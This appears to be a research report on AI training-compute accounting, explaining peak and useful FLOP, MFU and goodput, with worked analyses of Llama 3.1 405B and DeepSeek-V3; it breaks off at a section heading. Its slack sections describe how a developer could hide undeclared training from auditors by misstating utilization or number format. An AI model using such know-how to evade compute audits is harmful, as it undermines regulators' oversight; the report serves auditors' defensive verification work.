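# Hardware utilization uncertainty as a source of slack in AI compute accounting

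## Peak FLOP, useful FLOP and the gap between them

Compute accounting means estimating how much arithmetic an AI developer used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The largest training runs take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers track this total to plan their runs and control costs. Regulators are interested in it because models trained with more arithmetic tend to be more capable, and because an outsider may be able to check the total without seeing the model.

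*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to calculate total training compute. The first uses the size of the model and the quantity of training data to work out how many operations the mathematics requires. The second multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and their utilization rate, which is the fraction of that peak the chips achieved.

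Chips doing training run well below their data-sheet speed, and the shortfall varies widely between honest runs, which makes the utilization rate hard to estimate. An auditor checking whether a declared recipe accounts for all the work that a set of chips did has to guess this rate. If the guess is too low, undeclared training can fit into the difference between the guessed and actual rates. Slack is the chip capacity that an auditor cannot distinguish from honest inefficiency.

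### The peak rate of a chip

Most of the chips in question are graphics processing units (GPUs), and a GPU's peak speed is the product of three numbers. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), calculates it for the company's H100, a widely used training chip. The H100 has 132 processing blocks. Each block can perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle when multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers, and the maximum clock speed for that work is 1,830 million cycles a second. Multiplying the three gives 9.89e14 FLOP/s, where e14 means "times 10 to the 14th power" and FLOP/s is a rate, while FLOP is an amount.

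A chip's peak speed is calculated from its design, assuming that every unit works in every cycle at the top clock speed. In practice, the clock can run well below its maximum. Pedersen and colleagues repeatedly ran one large matrix multiplication on an H100, a workload that suits the chip about as well as any. Power and temperature management held the clock to an average of 1,352 MHz, 74% of the maximum. At that clock speed, the chip could have delivered only about three quarters of its listed speed, even if its matrix units had never paused.

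A chip's peak also depends on the number format, because shorter numbers are less precise but faster to multiply. In preliminary figures published at the H100's launch, NVIDIA (2022) listed 1,000 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit matrix work and 2,000 trillion for 8-bit. Both figures double with "sparsity", a feature that skips multiplications when half the values in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern. A slower plug-in card version of the H100 was listed at 800 trillion for 16-bit work. So the peak of "an H100" could be anywhere from 800 to 4,000 trillion FLOP/s, depending on the version, the format and whether sparsity is counted.

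An audit has to state explicitly how it defines peak capacity. Peak capacity is the number of chips × the seconds available × each chip's data-sheet FLOP/s at a stated number format, excluding any speedup from sparsity. The seconds available include time when the job was down.

### The arithmetic a recipe requires

Useful FLOP is the arithmetic that a training recipe mathematically requires. It excludes work that the chips repeat to save memory or to recover progress lost in a crash. For language models, a short rule derived from what a single layer does approximates useful FLOP well.

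A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text in pieces called tokens. A simple layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs holds a million parameters. To pass one token through it, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token. (Some software counts the pair as a single operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts two, because data sheets do.)

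Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the model's error. Every layer has two jobs here. It computes how the error depends on its own parameters, and it computes how the error depends on its inputs, so that the layer before it can do the same. Each job costs about as much as the forward pass, which makes 4 FLOP per parameter per token. The total is 6:

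Useful FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 14.4 trillion tokens therefore requires about 2.6e25 FLOP.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their layers into parallel blocks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. Such a model may have a trillion parameters but use 30 billion for each token, and the formula includes only those 30 billion. It also excludes parameters that aren't used in arithmetic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a mixture-of-experts model from the company Reflection, excludes the input embedding, which is a lookup table for tokens, but includes the output layer, which is a matrix multiplication.

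The rule omits attention, the operation by which each token draws on the tokens before it, which takes more compute per token as texts get longer. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes it by adding 12 × layers × model width × sequence length for each token. For a model shaped like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and texts of 2,048 tokens, that comes to 2.9e10 FLOP, under 3% of the 1.05e12 from the parameters. At 131,072 tokens, the attention term would be 1.8 times the parameter term, so the rule would miss most of the compute. Developers have done most of their training on shorter texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on long texts for only about 5% of its training, Erben and colleagues got 3.8e25 FLOP from the rule and 4.06e25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%.

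Other training stages can need a different multiplier. Frozen parameters take 4 FLOP instead of 6, since the chip skips the gradient for them. One common method of tuning a model on pairs of better and worse answers also runs a forward pass on a frozen reference copy of the model, which raises the multiplier to 8. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage took about 5e20 FLOP for Tülu 405B, which is built on Llama 3.1, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of Llama's original training compute.

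When a developer uses a conventional training recipe and declares it honestly, useful FLOP is the more certain side of the account. The estimate is normally off by a few percent, and by less if the developer also declares the architecture and text lengths.

### MFU, HFU and goodput

The standard measure of training efficiency is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. It is the useful FLOP a job completes per second divided by the peak FLOP/s of its chips, measured while training steps are running:

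MFU = (tokens per second × useful FLOP per token) ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

The 300-billion-parameter model needs 1.8e12 FLOP per token, so 10,000 chips with a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s each would process 5.6 million tokens a second at peak speed. If they process 2.5 million, MFU is 45%. Anyone who knows the model's shape and speed can calculate this without access to the chips' internals.

MFU is easy to confuse with the "GPU utilization" shown on monitoring dashboards. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that the dashboard figure can stay high while MFU drops, because a GPU that is moving data to and from memory still counts as busy.

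Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is the same ratio, except that its numerator also includes operations repeated to save memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and for a large model these may not fit in the chips' memory. A developer can discard most of them and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Redoing the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter to the usual 6, so HFU is a third higher than MFU.

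Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, show how much that choice can matter. They trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips. With full recomputation, MFU was 42.1%. After they arranged the memory better and recomputed only a few operations that take little compute, MFU rose to 54.2%. By the one-third rule, HFU in the first setup was about 56%, so the chips were doing arithmetic at much the same pace in both setups, but a quarter of the arithmetic in the first was repeated work. An auditor who knew only the model size, chip count and chip type could not have told which setup the developer used, and the slower one needs 29% more chip-time for the same recipe.

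Both ratios describe the job while it is running, and large jobs do not run continuously. When chips fail, the developer has to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and redo the steps that came after it. Goodput is the share of a run's wall-clock time that went into steps kept in the final training trajectory. Usage varies, and *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) calls a ratio of this kind "effective training time ratio" and reserves "goodput" for the productive work of a whole cluster. It counts time spent saving checkpoints and catching up from the last one as unproductive.

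*Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) illustrates the difference between MFU and goodput with a job that sustains 95% MFU on every step but spends only 60% of its time training on new data. Short jobs lose the largest share of their time. Startup took 34% of a 2.5-hour recommendation job, but would take 0.2% of a three-week language-model run.

For long runs, failures matter more than the initial startup. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days of language-model training on a cluster of 504 GPUs. Failures in 23 runs took up an average of 0.98 hours each, or 22.6 hours in total, 1.7% of the period. Loading the saved state and the data took 33 minutes on average at the start of a session. The job also used only 60 of the cluster's 63 machines, so an auditor who counted every chip in the cluster would overstate the job's capacity by 5%,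 even before considering efficiency.

End-to-end utilization is the useful FLOP of the whole recipe divided by peak capacity over the whole period. It equals MFU × goodput only roughly, because MFU differs between stages and some chips may be held in reserve. A job with 45% MFU and 90% goodput has an end-to-end utilization of about 40%. An audit needs this rate, but developers who publish a figure usually publish MFU.

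### Where the time goes in one training step

In a large training job, thousands of chips process one batch of text, pool their results and update the parameters before moving on to the next batch. The developer splits each layer across several chips, places successive groups of layers on different chips, and runs many copies of this arrangement, each on a different part of the batch.

The step starts with the forward pass. In each layer, a chip fetches parameters and inputs from memory, multiplies them and writes the result back. When the fetching takes longer than the multiplying, the arithmetic units sit idle. The chip also loses time on small operations between the big multiplications, such as rescaling the values. Pedersen and colleagues cite an estimate that these make up only 0.2% of the FLOP in a transformer layer, the building block of most language models. But they run on general-purpose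 units, which on the H100 are a sixteenth as fast as the matrix units, so even at full speed they would add about 3% to the time, and memory traffic makes them slower than that. The big multiplications also waste some computation, because the chip works in tiles of fixed size and fills incomplete tiles with zeros. In Pedersen and colleagues' tests, this padding added 2 to 3% on average for large matrices with convenient dimensions, and up to 9%.

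Chips that share a layer have to exchange partial results before the next layer can begin. Mixture-of-experts models add an exchange in which every chip sends tokens to the chips that hold the right experts. Engineers try to overlap this traffic with computation, so only the exposed part adds to training time. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) defines that part as communication time not hidden by useful compute. Measurements of mixture-of-experts training in *Piper* (2026) show that bandwidth drops sharply once the all-to-all exchange of tokens has to cross the network between machines.

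When successive groups of layers sit on different chips, they form a pipeline, and the developer splits each batch into smaller pieces (microbatches) to feed through it. The last stage is idle until the first microbatch arrives, and the first stage is idle while the last microbatches finish. *RPEG* (2026) gives the idle share for a standard schedule as (stages − 1) ÷ (microbatches + stages − 1). With 8 stages, the idle share is 18% (7 slots in 39) for 32 microbatches and 5% for 128. The batch may be too small to split that finely, so the idle share depends on training choices such as batch size as well as on engineering skill.

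When memory is short, the backward pass includes recomputing activations from the forward pass. Korthikanti and colleagues timed one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model at 7.7 milliseconds for the forward pass and 11.9 for the backward pass. Full recomputation lengthened the backward pass to 19.5 milliseconds, making the layer 39% slower overall. Based on operation counts alone, the slowdown would have been 33%. It was larger because some communication overlaps with computation in the backward pass but not in the forward pass, which recomputation repeats.

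At the end of each step, the copies of the model average their results, which can add little time. When Korthikanti and colleagues went from one copy of their 530-billion-parameter model to eight, the step grew from 37.83 to 39.15 seconds and MFU fell from 56.0% to 54.2%, and they had not yet tried to overlap this communication with computation. The averaging also makes every copy wait for the slowest one. A slow chip, machine or share of work that holds up a synchronized job in this way is called a straggler. If one chip in 10,000 takes 10% longer than the others, and nothing else in the step absorbs the delay, the whole step takes 10% longer.

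*Piper* combines most of these losses in one formula, in which MFU is the hardware's efficiency while it computes multiplied by the share of the step it spends computing. That share is what remains after pipeline idle time and communication. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, clock speed, memory traffic, padding and some recomputation limit the chips to 60% of peak while they compute. Pipeline idle time takes 8% of the step and exposed communication 17%, which leaves 75%, so MFU is 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%. None of these losses is unusually large, and another competent team with a faster network or a larger batch could reach an MFU ten percentage points higher.

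### From utilization to slack

An auditor checking a declaration knows the peak capacity, K, from the number and type of chips and the length of the period. The declared recipe gives the useful FLOP, F. If all the capacity went into the recipe, the end-to-end utilization must have been F/K, which we call the implied utilization.

Suppose, though, that the recipe really ran at a rate u, higher than F/K. It then needed only F/u of peak capacity, and K − F/u was left over. As a share of the total:

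Slack = 1 − (F/K)/u

For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s each have a total capacity K of 8.64e25 FLOP over 100 days. If the developer declares the 300-billion-parameter model from above, with F at 2.6e25 FLOP, the implied utilization is 30%, which looks unremarkable. But if the true utilization was 40%, training the model needed only 6.5e25 FLOP of peak capacity, which left about a quarter of K for other work. At the same 40%, that quarter would yield about 8.6e24 useful FLOP, a third as much as the declared model took.

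The result depends heavily on u. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60% for language-model training, measured as MFU.

| True end-to-end utilization | Peak capacity the recipe needed | Share of capacity left free | Useful FLOP the free share could yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3e26 | none: more than exists | none |
| 30.1% | 8.64e25 | 0% | 0 |
| 40% | 6.5e25 | 25% | 8.6e24 |
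| 50% | 5.2e25 | 40% | 1.7e25 |
| 60% | 4.3e25 | 50% | 2.6e25 |

The first row can be excluded because, at 20% utilization, these chips could not have trained the declared model in the time available. The amount of undeclared compute the auditor could miss therefore depends only on the upper end of the plausible range. At the utilization in the last row, the developer could have trained a second model as large as the declared one.

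Slack depends on the ratio of the declared and true utilization rates, not their difference. Understating utilization by ten percentage points frees a quarter of the capacity when the true rate is 40%, and half of it when the true rate is 20%. Erben and colleagues report that the recipe-based and hardware-based estimates usually agree, and differ by a factor of two at most even when some inputs are guesses. That is accurate enough to judge roughly how large a model is, but in an audit an error of that size could leave half of the data center's capacity unaccounted for.

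Errors in F also affect the slack estimate directly. If the auditor uses the short rule and misses 6% of the useful FLOP, as in the Llama comparison, the estimated slack in the example at 40% utilization is 25%, but the true slack is 20%. The number format doesn't affect the result as long as the auditor uses it consistently, because counting K at the 8-bit peak doubles K and halves both F/K and u. Combining an 8-bit K with a utilization rate measured against the 16-bit peak makes the calculation wrong by a factor of two. This mistake is easy to make because published figures differ in what they count.

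Epoch AI's older guidance suggests setting u to 30% for large language models, and at that value the example's books balance exactly. The same page mentions that Google trained its language model LaMDA at 56.5%, a rate that would have left 47% of the example's capacity free. A low figure is not suspicious in itself. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports an MFU of 1.43% for a recommendation model on six GPUs, a kind of model that typically does little matrix arithmetic. Published rates for comparable runs would help the auditor most, but they are scarce. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models in a later analysis of what drives the growth of training compute.

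A developer can exploit slack by understating its utilization and using the chip-hours saved for another job. This is easier than fitting extra work into the idle moments inside a training step, because those gaps are short and scattered and the main job already fills much of the chips' memory. Erben and colleagues think it likely, for similar reasons, that separate jobs rarely share a GPU in frontier training. In the example, the developer runs the recipe on all 10,000 chips at 40%, finishes on day 75, spends the other 25 days training something else, and declares a single 100-day run at 30%. Alternatively, it gives the recipe about 7,500 chips for the full period and uses the remaining 2,500 for the second job. In both cases the jobs run at ordinary efficiency, and the only false entry in the account is the utilization rate.

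## Llama 3.1 405B: a dense model and the cost of restarts

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It is a dense language model, meaning it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta chose this design over a mixture of experts to keep training as stable as possible. Developers of very large models have mostly moved to mixtures of experts since then, but this is still the best-documented dense training run of its size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, reports the training recipe, the chips' speed and a record of interruptions.

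### From the recipe to end-to-end utilization

Meta pre-trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13, or 3.8e25 useful FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports.

Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalog page that reproduces Meta's model card, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89e14 FLOP/s, those hours could supply 1.10e26 FLOP. End-to-end utilization was 3.8e25 ÷ 1.10e26, or about 35%. It was 37% using the detailed count of 4.06e25 useful FLOP from Erben and colleagues.

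Both figures are below the MFU that Meta measured while steps were running. It reported three configurations, all with batches of 16 million tokens:

| Chips | Text length (tokens) | FLOP/s per chip | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 trillion | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 trillion | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 trillion | 38% |

Pipeline idle time explains most of the drop in utilization from 43% to 41%. When Meta doubled the number of chips and kept the batch the same size, each copy of the model got half as much of the batch, so fewer microbatches passed through its pipeline. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie et al., 2025) puts the idle time at 5% of computing time for the larger share and 12% for the smaller one. The extra idle time alone would slow each chip by about 6%, and the measured slowdown was 7%.

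Uneven work caused more delay with long texts. Meta packed several documents into one text and let tokens attend only to their own document, so chips that received long documents had more to compute. In a profile of a job on about 8,000 chips, Chu and colleagues found that the slowest chip computed for 1.44 times as long as the fastest. Waiting for the slowest chip in a group took about 5% of the total time.

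These losses are already inside the 38% to 43%, so they can't explain why the end-to-end figure is lower still. Most of the run used 8,192-token texts, so 41% is a reasonable starting point. About two of the six points between 41% and 35% come from the short rule, which leaves out attention. MFU formulas commonly include it, so 37% is probably the better figure to compare with Meta's. (Even that depends on how one counts. NVIDIA's benchmarking formula for this model gives 2.17e16 FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the short rule. Applied to all 15.6 trillion tokens, it would put end-to-end utilization at nearly 38%.)

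Downtime seems to account for the remaining four points. Meta reports that it spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, and 41% × 90% is 37%. The match isn't conclusive, because 90% is a lower bound. If the true share was 95%, the result would be 39%, and something else would have to account for two of the four points.

One possible cause is the early part of the run, because smaller batches tend to increase pipeline idle time. Meta used batches of 4 million and then 8 million tokens for the first 2.87 trillion tokens, 18% of the total, and gives no MFU for those batch sizes. Another possible cause is that the chip-hours may include post-training, whose operations aren't counted in the 3.8e25 FLOP. The model card describes the chip-hours only as the total GPU time required for training each model. The published figures aren't enough to separate these causes from restarts.

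The model card also lists chip-hours for two smaller Llama 3.1 models, which Meta trained with similar recipes on a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. By the short rule, the 70-billion-parameter model's 7.0 million chip-hours imply an end-to-end utilization of 25%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's 1.46 million imply 14%. Attention makes up more of the arithmetic in smaller models, but counting it in full for 8,192-token texts raises these figures only to about 29% and 18%. The hours may cover more than one pass through the recipe, or the smaller models may have run less efficiently. An auditor who applied the large model's 35% to the two smaller models would conclude that over a quarter of the 70B model's chip-hours, and 60% of the 8B model's, had gone to something else.

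### The interruption log

Meta counted 466 interruptions in a 54-day period of pre-training. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance such as firmware upgrades or for changes to the configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected and came once every 3.1 hours on average.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU's main memory | 72 | 17% |
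| Other GPU problems | 48 | 11% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a machine | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

The shares in the table are calculated from the counts. Meta's paper gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs and 58.7% for all GPU problems, but the counts, 148 and 268 out of 419, work out to 35% and 64%.

Automation handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three required significant manual work. The period lasted 1,296 hours and effective training time was more than 90%, so Meta lost less than 130 hours. Even if interruptions caused all of that loss, each accounted for less than 17 minutes on average.

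The 54 days are easy to mistake for the length of the run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives the length of pre-training as 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. That would be only 21 million chip-hours, whereas the run's 30.84 million would take 78 days on that many GPUs. With the lower figure, the short rule would give an end-to-end utilization of 50%, well above the highest MFU that Meta measured in any configuration. An auditor can catch this kind of error with the same arithmetic, because end-to-end utilization can't exceed in-step MFU if both use the same count of useful FLOP.

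### What a failure costs

Besides the work done since the last checkpoint, a failure costs the time that the job stands still while software or staff find the fault and restart it. Failures can strike at any point between two checkpoints, so on average they destroy half an interval's work. The expected loss per failure is therefore half the checkpoint interval plus the time for detection and restart. Dividing by the mean time between failures gives the share of time lost, to which one adds the time spent writing checkpoints:

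Share of time lost ≈ (t/2 + r)/M + c/t

Here t is the checkpoint interval, r is the time to detect a failure and restart, M is the mean time between failures, and c is the pause to write one checkpoint.

For Llama's cluster, M was 186 minutes. Suppose that Meta saved a checkpoint every 10 minutes and needed 10 minutes to detect a failure and restart. Each failure would then waste an average of 15 minutes, or 8.1% of the time between failures. Writing a checkpoint might pause training for 2.5 seconds, which adds 0.4%, bringing the total to 8.5%. That fits Meta's "more than 90%", although Meta's account of the run's reliability includes neither the checkpoint interval nor the restart time.

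A cluster six times larger, with 98,304 chips of the same quality, would have a failure every 31 minutes. If everything else stayed the same, it would lose 49% of its time.

Checkpointing more often reduces the amount of redone work but increases the total time spent writing checkpoints. The best interval is √(2cM), which is 3.9 minutes for the smaller cluster and 1.6 minutes for the larger one.

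| Checkpoint interval | Detection and restart | Time lost, 16,384 chips | Time lost, 98,304 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 10 min | 8.5% | 49% |
| Best | 10 min | 7.5% | 37% |
| Best | 3 min | 3.7% | 15% |

With the best checkpoint interval, writing checkpoints and redoing lost work take 2.1% of the time on the smaller cluster and 5.2% on the larger one, an increase by a factor of √6. Tuning the interval has limited benefit because the time spent on detection and restarts grows faster, by a factor of six.

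The formula can also be used to check claims about how a developer ran a job. In *FFTrainer*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute a 30-minute checkpoint interval to Meta and calculate that a failure every three hours would then cut MFU by 19%. Their result implies about 24 minutes of recovery per failure. Neither the checkpoint interval nor the 19% loss fits this run well. The loss contradicts Meta's 90%, and with checkpoints half an hour apart, redone work alone would average 15 minutes per interruption, when the total time lost can have averaged only 17.

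### Why one estimate is 1% and another is 10%

In Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* (2024), Erben and Erdil estimated a much smaller loss for this run. They estimated that a checkpoint held 4,860 gigabytes, which Meta's storage could write in about 2.4 seconds, and assumed that Meta saved checkpoints at the optimal interval of roughly 4 minutes. Under these assumptions, saving checkpoints and redoing lost work took 2.1% of the time. Multiplying 41% MFU by the remaining 97.9% gives 40.1%, a loss of about one percentage point. Erben and colleagues later cited this as an estimated 1% reduction in utilization.

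Their formula gives a loss so far below Meta's 10% mainly because it has no term for detection and restart. Elsewhere in the article, they estimate that loading the saved state back onto the chips takes about 5 minutes. Adding this alone would more than double the loss, to 4.8%. Meta's figure also covers the 47 planned interruptions. If checkpoints and redone work did take 2.1%, up to 7.9% is left for everything else, or up to about 13 minutes for each of the 466 interruptions. That is a believable average for a job of this size, so the two figures are compatible.

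However, an auditor who treated the 1% as the whole loss from failures would expect an end-to-end utilization of 40%, find 37%, and wrongly conclude that 8% of the capacity, some 2.4 million chip-hours, was missing. Conversely, a developer that had lost only 2% of its time could declare a loss of 10% and have about the same number of chip-hours free for undeclared work.

### Restart losses since 2024

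Most of the detailed restart records that developers have published since then cover mixture-of-experts models or jobs of unspecified design. These records still help in judging dense runs, because hardware failures and restart procedures depend mostly on the chips, the network and the software.

Wan and colleagues report up to 97% effective training time for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance. In their data, restart times vary so much that a single figure is misleading. Most failures produce an error message, so software detects them in about a minute and locates the faulty machine in 2 to 15 minutes. But more than a tenth of incidents give no clear signal. A job that hangs may log nothing until a timeout expires after 30 or 60 minutes, and the team took over an hour and a half to diagnose one such hang by hand. If nine failures in ten take 10 minutes each and the tenth takes 90,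 the average is 18 minutes, and the tenth failure accounts for half of the lost time.

Some downtime comes from engineers' own changes to code or data rather than from faults. Such changes caused 17% of the incidents that ByteDance recorded on its platform over three months. On one 1,000-GPU job, the team started 28 runs in ten days, and MFU rose as they tuned the software. An honest developer may therefore have more restarts than hardware faults would explain, and its MFU may vary during the job.

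Small clusters can tolerate much slower recovery. *From Detection to Recovery* reports a median downtime on 504 GPUs of 1.9 hours when software retried the job automatically and 3.3 hours when operators restarted it by hand. Llama's cluster had a failure every 3.1 hours, so a downtime of 1.9 hours per failure would have consumed about 60% of the run.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's more recent experience. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, twice as many as Llama 3.1 used, achieved 95% to 97% effective training time. The paper projects a much lower share at 100,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes and 10 minutes to recover, only 8 minutes in 18 would be productive, or 44%, before subtracting time spent redoing work.

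Restarts also take longer on larger clusters. In tests, setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Dividing the cluster into groups of thousands of chips, each training its own copy of the model, meant that only the group with the fault had to restart. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the calculated effective time to 80%.

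The 44% figure depends heavily on the 18 minutes between interruptions, which seems pessimistic next to the paper's own data. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server as in Llama's cluster, 98,000 GPUs would have an interruption about every 51 minutes. If each one stalled training for 10 minutes, the cluster would be training 80% of the time even with ordinary full restarts. Newer or less settled hardware may well fail more often, but an auditor shouldn't accept 44% as the normal result for a cluster of this size.

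Restarting one group at a time also complicates the accounting, because effective training time includes periods when the other groups carry on while thousands of chips in the failed group contribute nothing. Multiplying MFU by effective training time would then overstate end-to-end utilization, unless the developer also reports how many chips took part in each step.

Goodput in these large jobs has ranged from about 97% down to the 77.0% in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, where a job typically lost about an hour per restart. A developer that achieved 97% and declared 77% would have about a fifth of its capacity to spare. Machines that slow down without crashing would add to this slack, because they reduce in-step MFU instead of goodput.

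A log of interruptions makes a false goodput claim harder to sustain, because the developer has to account for both the number of failures and their length. At Llama's rate of nearly nine interruptions a day, goodput would fall to 77% only if each interruption lost about 38 minutes of training on average, more than twice the highest average possible for Meta's run.

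## DeepSeek-V3: how definitions change the utilization figure

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which NVIDIA made to comply with US export controls. DeepSeek published enough about the run for outsiders to recalculate its utilization under different counting conventions.

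### One run, two utilization rates

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training. The short rule puts the useful FLOP at 6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13, or 3.3e24. The H800's peak for 16-bit matrix work is 9.89e14 FLOP/s, the same as the H100's, so the chip-hours could supply 9.5e24 FLOP. That makes end-to-end utilization 35%.

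However, DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Measured against the 8-bit peak, end-to-end utilization was 17%. An auditor who compared this with the 16-bit figure of 35% for Llama 3.1 405B would suspect that half of DeepSeek's chip-hours had gone to something else.

The chip-hour total also depends on a definition. DeepSeek states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million. So the company seems to have calculated the total from its training speed instead of metering the hours. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a later paper on the hardware, supports this. It reports a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on the 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.667 million chip-hours,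 so the reported total leaves no time for restarts.

DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll the model back to an earlier state, but some machines must have failed. At Llama's failure rate per chip, the run would have had about 52 unexpected interruptions. If each had wasted 17 minutes, the most that Meta can have lost per interruption on average, the true chip-hours would be about 1% higher than the declared ones. If each had wasted 1.9 hours, the median for automatic retries on the 504-GPU cluster described earlier, the true total would be nearly 8% higher.

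### Why a mixed-precision run has no single peak

Mixed-precision training uses several number formats. DeepSeek kept 16-bit or 32-bit numbers for operations that are sensitive to rounding or that use too little compute for a faster format to save much. These include attention, normalization, the output layer and the gating that picks each token's experts.

The peak for a mixed-precision run would have to be a blend, weighted by the amount of arithmetic in each format. Zhao, Deng and colleagues' figures imply about 219 billion FLOP per token for parameter multiplications and 31 billion for attention. If all the parameter multiplications ran in 8-bit and attention ran in 16-bit, a chip at peak speed would need 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.14 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek's chips took 0.65 milliseconds, so they ran at 22% of the blended peak. The output layer actually ran in 16-bit, and counting it that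 way would raise the percentage slightly.

This calculation still uses the 8-bit peak without adjusting for the work needed to limit rounding error. DeepSeek found that the H800's matrix units keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the partial sums to the chip's general-purpose units after every 128 terms and finished the addition there in 32-bit. This slows a single stream of multiplications, so DeepSeek ran two streams at once to hide most of the delay. A developer that accepted more rounding error for more speed, or kept more operations in 16-bit, would have a different blended peak.

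An audit is simpler if it measures all runs against the peak for a single number format, and the 16-bit peak is the more practical choice because DeepSeek and Meta both report MFU against it. But chips working in 8-bit could in principle exceed 100% of the 16-bit peak, so the highest utilization observed in 16-bit runs is not an upper limit for an 8-bit run.

The declared recipe must also include the number format. Otherwise a developer could train in 8-bit, declare a 16-bit run and use the time saved for something else. For V3, about 88% of the arithmetic could run in 8-bit, which would shorten the run by up to 44% if arithmetic alone determined its length. The real saving would be smaller because chips also spend time on communication and memory traffic.

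### Which operations count

Zhao, Deng and colleagues give two MFU figures for the same training speed, 43.7% and 38.9%, both measured against the 16-bit peak. The figures differ only in how attention is counted. Each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so almost half the entries in a table of scores for every pair of tokens are never needed. The higher figure includes the whole table, as NVIDIA's training framework Megatron does, while the lower one includes only the part the model uses, known as the causal half.

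The causal count is correct under the definition of useful FLOP, because the recipe doesn't require the other half of the attention table. But the attention formula given earlier counts the whole table, so an auditor who adds it to the short rule will overstate the useful FLOP.

Dividing the reported FLOP/s by the tokens each chip processed per second gives 280 billion FLOP per token with full attention and 250 billion with causal attention. The short rule, which omits attention, gives 222 billion, 11% below the causal count. For Llama 3.1 405B at the same text length of 4,096 tokens, Zhao, Deng and colleagues' count is less than 1% above the rule's figure. The omission matters more for V3 because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token but still does attention in full. With texts of 32,768 tokens, which DeepSeek used in a short later stage, even causal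 attention would take more arithmetic than the parameters.

The rule also seems to leave out a small module that DeepSeek trained alongside the model to predict one more token ahead. The module has one layer, compared with 61 in the main model, and requires a second pass through the output layer, so it probably adds a few percent to the training compute. DeepSeek can discard the module after training, so an outsider who counts the finished model's parameters may miss it.

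Recomputation made little difference in this run. DeepSeek recomputed only the normalization steps and some projections inside the attention layers, and calls the overhead minor. Recomputing the whole forward pass would have raised the utilization figure from 35% to 46% if the auditor counted the repeated work and chip-hours stayed the same. Full recomputation would have been a reasonable way to save memory on these machines. *Memory: a Hopper case study*, part of a series of worked analyses of V3's training, describes memory as tight on 2,048 H800s.

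### Which peak

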